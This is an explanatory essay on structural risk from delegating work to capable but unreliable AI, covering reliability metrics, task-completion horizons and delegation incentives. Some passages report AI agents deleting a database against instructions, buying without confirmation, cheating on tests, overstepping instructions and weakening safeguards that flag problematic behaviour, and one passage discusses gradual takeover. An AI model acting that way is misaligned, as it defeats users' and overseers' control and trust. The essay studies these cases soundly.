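# Structural risk from mass deployment of capable but unreliable AI

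## What are structural risk and a jagged stall?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence is risk that comes from how the technology changes incentives and dependencies across a society. Changing the behaviour of any one person or company would barely reduce it. The idea applies to AI today because organisations give AI systems a large share of routine mental work, such as sorting, summarising and drafting, while those systems still fail in ways that are hard to predict. A "jagged stall" is a hypothetical future in which AI stays strong at routine work but stops getting more reliable or better at long tasks that need judgment.

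Hiring is a well-documented example. Many large employers use software to screen applicants before any person looks at them, and they buy that software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the play of at least 50 current employees in the role, and the model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. About 42% of applications scored below 0.5, which meant "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

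Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got "do not recommend" from all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. This is partly because 42 of the models served more than one company, and pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against a person at several employers. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an older experiment, with 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. They did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so their data cannot show which rejections were mistakes. But if the software is wrong about someone, it will tend to be wrong about them at many companies. Such errors would be an example of correlated failure, in which many systems or users fail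 at the same time, or on the same cases, because of a shared cause.

A second worry is deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because a machine does it. A recruiter who sees only the applicants that software has passed gets little practice at judging the others. It seems plausible that this dulls judgment over the years, but the pymetrics records contain no evidence on it because they cover only applicants, not recruiters.

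Fragile dependence is reliance on a service whose loss would halt work because no tested substitute remains. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand, and the number has grown since. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account from May 2026, the same researchers put entry-level applications at nearly three times their 2022 level, as AI tools make it easier to apply. An employer that turned off its screening software would therefore have more applications to review than it did before adopting the software.

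The pymetrics models were simple compared with today's language models, which people now also use for routine judgments. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported findings by Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, on software that writes up medical consultations. The NHS uses 27 such products, and regulators treat none of them as a medical device.

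### Misuse, accident and structure

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both perspectives focus mainly on the last step in the causal chain, so they lead policymakers to the same kinds of remedy, such as punishing the culprit, restricting the tool or training the engineer.

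Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking whether the danger would fall much if the one agent closest to the harm behaved differently. If it would, a misuse or accident analysis has found the right place to intervene. In many situations the danger would stay about the same, which means the causes lie in the agent's surroundings. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

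Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as a historical example. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove much about how large its effect was.

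AI can change the structure around it, and that structure can also shape how people build and use AI. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI weapons. In early 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although the first commentary had blamed a brittle vision system. Uber's engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but anyone in that job would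 have faced the same pressure.

In the hiring case, the result of the test depends on which agent one picks. If a single employer dropped pymetrics, an applicant with low scores would still be screened by the same models at the others. If pymetrics rebuilt its models, screening would change at many employers at once. A dominant supplier is one agent, so on a literal reading its faults might not count as structural. Employers converge on a few suppliers mainly because they get thousands of applicants per job and have nobody to read the applications. These reasons, which are the steep slope in this case, would remain if any one supplier reformed or disappeared.

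*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, keeps this test. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. It also splits the earlier "accident" category into misalignment and mistakes. Under misalignment, an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and this includes active loss of control. Under mistakes, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

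Shah and colleagues then set both mistakes and structural risks aside. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, works well on mistakes. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot supply. Mass delegation to unreliable AI, in which many people let AI systems do tasks or make decisions without redoing the work, involves both kinds of risk. Each error may be an ordinary mistake that testing could have caught, but incentives determine whether anyone does the testing and whether thousands of users all skip it for the same reason. The expectation that mistakes are less likely to cause severe harm therefore depends on how well people carry out the safety engineering.

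Two other papers look at how such effects compound. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) treats the misuse of AI tools for reasoning under uncertainty as a risk that interactions across society can amplify disproportionately. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) gives feedback loops their own category, alongside causes in social structure and causes in the AI system. Such a loop would arise if people whose skills had declined delegated more, causing their skills to decline further.

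### The dispute over the category

Some people who use the term don't think it names a distinct kind of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written with Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and had structural causes. If so, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural", but one can still ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

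The post's examples of risks with structural causes also include a version of takeover risk, which is the risk that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. In these scenarios, competent, well-meaning organisations hand control to AI systems bit by bit, because that is the only way to stay competitive, until the systems control the future. Because the two risks overlap, anyone who claims that one would rise and the other fall in a jagged stall has to say which takeover scenarios they mean.

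In a later comment on the post, a co-author called the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing. The co-author argued that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the cause to be "mostly" one of them.

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (“x-risk,” the risk of human extinction or a disaster on that scale) is structural, like climate change. In Krueger's view, calling it accidental excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests a villain, when the likelier culprit is someone willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

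The replies on the Alignment Forum were mixed. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents suggests developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push against care. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for harm that the operators did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that AI catastrophe means bad people using AI to cause harm on purpose. Byrnes was also unsure how much of the disagreement was about the connotations of "accident" and how much was about what will actually go wrong.

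Much of the dispute seems to be about wording, but the counterfactual test is still useful for deciding whether to focus on one developer or on the pressures that all developers and users share. It is much less useful for categorizing and counting risks.

### Jaggedness and the three things that could stall

Jaggedness means performing some tasks at an expert level while failing at others that people find no harder. The metaphor dates from 2023. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *The Shape of AI*, an essay by one of the people who coined "jagged frontier", stresses that the pattern does not match human intuitions about difficulty. Users therefore cannot assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will manage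 an easier one.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, $z'_i$, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people on task $i$, with a cap at (for example) three in either direction. The jaggedness index is the spread of these values over all $N$ tasks:

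$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model has an index of zero if it trails people by the same margin on every task, or if it beats them by the same margin on every task. People are also better at some tasks than others, so the index counts only departures from the human pattern.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with just two benchmarks, which are far too few to characterise a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores, or about 1.50. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the baseline, so the index falls to 0.91 while the average rises from 0.49 to 1.38. The example shows that average ability and unevenness are separate quantities, although in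 this case both improved.

Average capability could thus stall, and so could reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds and how limited the harm is when it fails. An average score shows little about reliability. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can flip a model's performance, so a model that is very good on average may still be hard to use productively. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise cautions that an excellent benchmark result is not the same as reliability inside a government institution.

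Long-horizon judgment is the ability to keep a long task on course by deciding what to do when the instructions run out, noticing when an earlier step went wrong, and recovering. It depends partly on reliability. Coey's *On Jaggedness* treats autonomous work as a chain of tasks in which one weak link spoils the result. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that failures are independent and that any failure is fatal. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time then finishes about 37% of such jobs, while 99.9% reliability per step raises that to about 90%. But a system can have either ability without the other. It might carry out every step of a bad plan correctly, or make frequent mistakes and catch them all.

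Coey also expects new sequences of tasks to appear, made up of steps that AI excels at. If firms reorganise their work this way, they could become more dependent on AI even if the AI does not improve.

In a jagged stall, average performance on routine tasks stays high, and may even rise slowly, while reliability and long-horizon judgment stop improving. Researchers usually think a takeover would require long-horizon judgment, because an AI system trying to seize control would have to carry a plan through many dependent steps while people tried to stop it, and then keep control. A system that loses track of a long task, or cannot recover from its own errors, would probably fail along the way.

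AI progress has not stalled as of December 2026. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and it has risen further since.

The hypothetical is still worth examining, partly because governments already plan for versions of it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), considers how AI innovation might advance or slow down. The Government Office for Science has two scenarios in which progress slows. In "Slow Burn", adoption is limited and security measures contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, job losses are considerable and many harms are not contained. Severe risk from misaligned systems appears in a different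 scenario, "Take-Off", where progress accelerates. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they put capability on a single axis, so neither slowdown is quite a jagged stall. But they suggest that the harm that accompanies slower progress can vary greatly, depending on how widely and safely people use existing AI.

A stall might also be partial. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* argues that we should expect AI capabilities to remain extremely uneven. If they do, some occupations could spend years with AI that is good enough to delegate to but too erratic to leave unsupervised, regardless of progress at the frontier. Delegation can also cause harm without frontier models. The pymetrics records end in December 2022, about a month after ChatGPT's release, and the software that rejected some people ten times out of ten was only a classifier that scored their performance in online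 games.

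## How reliable are today's most capable AI systems?

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 can finish far longer tasks than those of a year earlier, but they still give different results on different attempts at the same task. Published scores mostly obscure this, because a typical score is only the share of test tasks a system gets right. Two AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running code or issuing refunds, as well as write) could both score 80% but differ in how they fail. One always succeeds on the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, at every attempt. Users can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent, but they can't do this with the second, because it may fail today at a task it completed yesterday.

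An average also gives every failure the same weight, whether an agent has misformatted a date or deleted a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents that did well in their developers' tests and then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

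### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in these fields want a system to behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with disturbances (robustness), fail only when people can anticipate it (predictability) and do limited harm when it fails (safety). The group turned these four properties into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

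Four of the metrics concern consistency. For users the most important is probably outcome consistency, which compares repeated attempts at the same task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, although they are equally accurate. The other consistency metrics measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary.

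Each of the three robustness metrics is an agent's accuracy under one kind of disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy. The first disturbance is a fault in the agent's tools, such as a timeout. The second is a harmless format change, such as a database returning its fields in a new order. The third is a rewording of the instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

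Predictability depends on the confidence that an agent reports after finishing a task. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. But if an agent succeeds on 80% of all its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help users tell which tasks it failed. A separate metric, discrimination, measures how often the agent gives a success higher confidence than a failure. The Brier score combines both in one number.

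Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by having a language model check the record of each task for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. One metric tracks how many tasks have no violations, and another tracks how severe the violations are. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averages hide rare disasters. By their formula, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did the worst possible harm in the remaining 1% would get a safety score of 0.99.

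They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. The team also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%.

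Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, and the three companies' models did about equally well. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, so an agent that could solve a task often failed when it tried again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, which is strange because a tool failure such as a timeout seems like the bigger obstacle.

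Calibration improved noticeably, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, and recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Good calibration helps someone checking an agent's work estimate roughly how many answers are wrong, but without good discrimination it is hard to tell which ones.

The evidence is narrow. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, 26 customer-service tasks is a small sample, and the team used only one software setup for each benchmark. Errors in a benchmark can also distort measures of reliability. When the team dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, agents looked much better calibrated, because the answer key had marked confident, correct work as wrong. The study also doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models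 of late 2026.

Accuracy and reliability are also much less independent when accuracy is very high. Rabanser and colleagues treat them as independent, and at 80% accuracy they largely are, as the steady and erratic agents illustrate. At 99%, however, even an agent whose failures were completely random would have an outcome consistency of about 0.96. The finding of small gains therefore applies to tasks that agents still fail fairly often, and it might not hold for tasks they have nearly mastered.

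### How long a task can AI finish?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the fall in an AI agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task and times the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half. Task length is measured in human working time, and an agent that completes a two-hour task usually needs much less than two hours.

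In its update of 20 November, METR put the longest 50% horizon among public models at 27 hours. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier set of tasks was too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer ones.

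GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its chance of success differed from task to task, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether GPT-5 succeeded near its limit therefore depended partly on the task and partly on chance.

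The trend in these horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

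Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor does not always take the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain their recent gains.

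AI systems also sometimes cheat on tests, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. An unattended agent that passed a test this way at work would leave its user with unfinished work that appears complete.

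### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% success rate is of little use to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter standards. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so that the agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines with the length of the task as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon $H$ is the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

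$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

The longest task that an agent completes with probability $p$ then has length $H \log_2(1/p)$. For a horizon $H$ of 27 hours, this is about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%.

Ord no longer thinks the risk is constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk per minute rise or fall during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

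$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/H)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the risk per minute is constant. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, so the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. This pattern can arise when an agent can do some tasks but not others, because the hopeless attempts fail early. GPT-5's results suggest such a mixture. The new curve gives a higher chance of success than the constant-risk curve on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and a lower chance on shorter ones.

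The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task if risk is constant ($k = 1$) | Longest task if risk declines ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

Every figure below the first row is an extrapolation, but METR's published 80% horizons offer a partial check. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The constant-risk model predicts 44 minutes, while Ord's declining-risk correction predicts 21, which is much closer in this case.

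No such check exists at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could swing the result. Ord adds that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The two-second figure in the last row is therefore very uncertain. Under both curves, though, a system can have a horizon of more than a day and still fall short of 99% on a one-hour task. Even 99% is a low standard compared with aviation, where regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

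These stricter horizons seem to lengthen along with the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels, and Hamilton's $k$ has changed little as models have improved. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach one hour in about five months under constant risk and in about 20 months under declining risk. In a jagged stall, the 99% horizon would stay where it is, and a user who needed 99% reliability could leave an agent unsupervised only on quite small tasks.

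This is more encouraging than the flat results on GAIA, but the two studies measure different things. An agent's time horizon rises if it succeeds more often on long tasks, while its outcome consistency rises only if its results on each task vary less.

### Results on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people whose times serve as the human baseline knew little about the projects beforehand, much like new hires. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole, not just on what an automatic test can check.

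OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well AI agents do messier work, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

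On the two curves above, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete between 83% and 93% of three-hour tasks, about twice the rate OpenAI saw. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's agents may not have had that horizon and its researchers' tasks differ from METR's. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They probably handed over harder work as the agents got better, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

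In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that benchmark-based projections give a time horizon at 80% success that is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data support, and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections convert a general index of AI capability into a METR-style horizon, so the ratios depend on that conversion as well as on the companies' data. The exact multiples are uncertain, but METR's own warnings also suggest that benchmark-based horizons are too long.

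Models that score highest on general tests can still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

METR's November update also included work that depends on judgment. In one exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, where models a year earlier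 were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but are still not good at it.

### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects AI to remain very uneven, and there is a plausible reason it would. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. As Newsroom America explains, this works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. While that remains true, each round of training should improve work that a computer can check more than work that depends on judgment.

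Reliability has improved unevenly, perhaps for a related reason. Calibration and safety improved, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained for them deliberately. Consistency and discrimination mostly did not improve, perhaps because they are harder to train for or because developers did not make them a priority. In the second case, the lag could shrink quickly once developers worked on it.

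Unevenness could also persist but matter less. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in every field kept doubling at the same pace, the ratios between them would stay the same. But if that pace were one doubling every 3.6 months, a field whose horizon was a hundred times shorter than that of software would be only about two years behind. An occupation where AI is too erratic today would then face a delay rather than a permanent barrier, though the delay would be much longer if progress stalled.

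Specific weaknesses have often disappeared quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI also built a test of whether models go beyond what their instructions allow when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

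Success on the mathematics problems and the games is weak evidence about judgment, because a computer can check the answers to both. The test of overstepping is closer to what people who delegate work care about, but good behaviour in a test may not carry over to every real task. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

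Applying the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues to successive models would help show whether their weak areas are catching up or the gaps are just moving elsewhere. The tasks should be wide-ranging and include ones only people can grade. So far the evidence suggests that most individual gaps are temporary, but that some unevenness will remain for years. Judgment still appears to be improving, since OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks doubled in seven months and METR's evaluation-design exercise also shows progress.

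If AI systems' judgment stopped improving, however, it would be hard to tell. Newsroom America cites Matt Putz of METR, who expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Scores on checkable tasks could keep rising for some time after judgment stopped improving, and organisations would probably keep delegating more work in the meantime.

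## Why do people delegate to AI that makes mistakes, and can they check it?

People delegate work to AI that makes mistakes because they keep most of the time it saves, while the harm from an error often falls partly on someone else. They can check the work, but careful checking takes much of the time saved, and people are poor at spotting rare errors.

OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Many of them probably only ask questions, and a much smaller group hands over whole tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% of the total, for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming.

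Some consumer agents now act without supervision. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), OpenAI's Dots have their own cloud computers and browsers and keep working when the user is away. When OpenAI opened Dots to cheaper subscriptions in December, Fortune reported that they could send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

AI companies have delegated more to AI than most. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly wrote 80% of the company's code in June (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and 90% by the autumn (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). These figures overstate how much judgment Anthropic has handed over, since an engineer may still decide what the code should do. A September headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives a much lower figure for how much of the development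 of new models Claude leads.

AI use is still limited in most workplaces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding from late 2025 that 21% of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. But people who adopt agents can use them for much of the week. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

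### A model of the incentive

Suppose that delegating a task saves the user an amount $b$. The AI gets the task wrong with probability $e$, and an error causes a loss $L$, of which the user bears a share $s$. The user comes out ahead by delegating if

$$b > s \cdot e \cdot L$$

For society as a whole, the losses that fall on other people count too, so delegation pays only if

$$b > e \cdot L$$

A consultant might save $20 worth of time by using AI to prepare a document for a client. If the AI makes a serious error in 2% of documents, and each one costs $5,000, of which the consultant bears 10%, then the expected cost of errors per document is $10 for the consultant and $100 in total. The consultant therefore gains $10 from each document, while society as a whole loses $80.

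With these numbers, delegation benefits society only if the error rate is below 0.4%, but the consultant will delegate at any rate below 4%. Making the consultant bear the whole loss would close this gap, as some liability rules try to do. A smaller share would be enough in this example, because the consultant would stop delegating once it passed 20%.

In the model, a person doing the task makes no mistakes. If the consultant working alone would make the same error 1.5% of the time, the AI adds only half a percentage point, or $25 in expected losses, and society is $5 worse off per document. If people make the error at least as often as the AI does, society gains from delegation. Estimating the real effect therefore requires both the human and AI error rates, and organisations often know neither.

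Users also act on the error rate they expect, which they can easily misjudge because an AI system's abilities are uneven. A consultant who believed the error rate was 0.5% would expect to lose only $2.50 per document to errors.

Competition strengthens the incentive to delegate. If rival firms delegate and cut their prices, a firm that refuses will lose customers. If refusing costs the firm $30 in lost business per document, for example, it would be willing to delegate at error rates of up to 10%. Society does not gain that $30, because the business moves from one firm to another.

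In *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik predicts that everybody will deploy AI and objects only to "speed for its own sake". The pressure to keep up makes unreliable AI a structural risk. A cautious firm can reduce its own errors, but if its customers leave for less cautious firms, the total number of errors may barely change.

### What checking costs

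Now suppose the consultant can check each document for $12 worth of time, and fixing an error costs nothing once someone has found it. The table shows the average result per document.

| What the consultant does | Consultant's gain (dollars) | Society's gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 0 | 0 |
| Delegates without checking | 10 | −80 |
| Delegates and catches 95% of errors | 7.50 | 3 |
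| Delegates and catches 70% of errors | 5 | −22 |

A very good check turns society's loss into a small gain, but the consultant does better by skipping it. If the check catches fewer than 92% of errors, society would be better off if the consultant had written the document without AI.

Checking gets harder as AI produces more. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, according to The Next Web. At Anthropic, code per engineer has grown about 45-fold, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need 45 hours to read 45 times as much with the same care.

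Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that automating one stage of a process moves the bottleneck to the next. Once Claude was writing the code, reviewing it became the bottleneck. In one project, a developer used Claude to rewrite Bun, a widely used programming tool, in six days, a job Cherny said would have taken a human team roughly a year. Having people review every line at the usual pace would have used up much of the time saved. Anthropic instead had a team of Claude instances review the code, which is fast, but the reviewers may miss errors that they and the writer are both prone to.

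People may also have less time to read carefully. An analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that sells workplace monitoring software, found that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after workers adopted AI, while uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the analysis as a sign that AI has not reduced workloads. The before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the change, but checking a long document or complicated code does require uninterrupted time.

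### How well people catch errors

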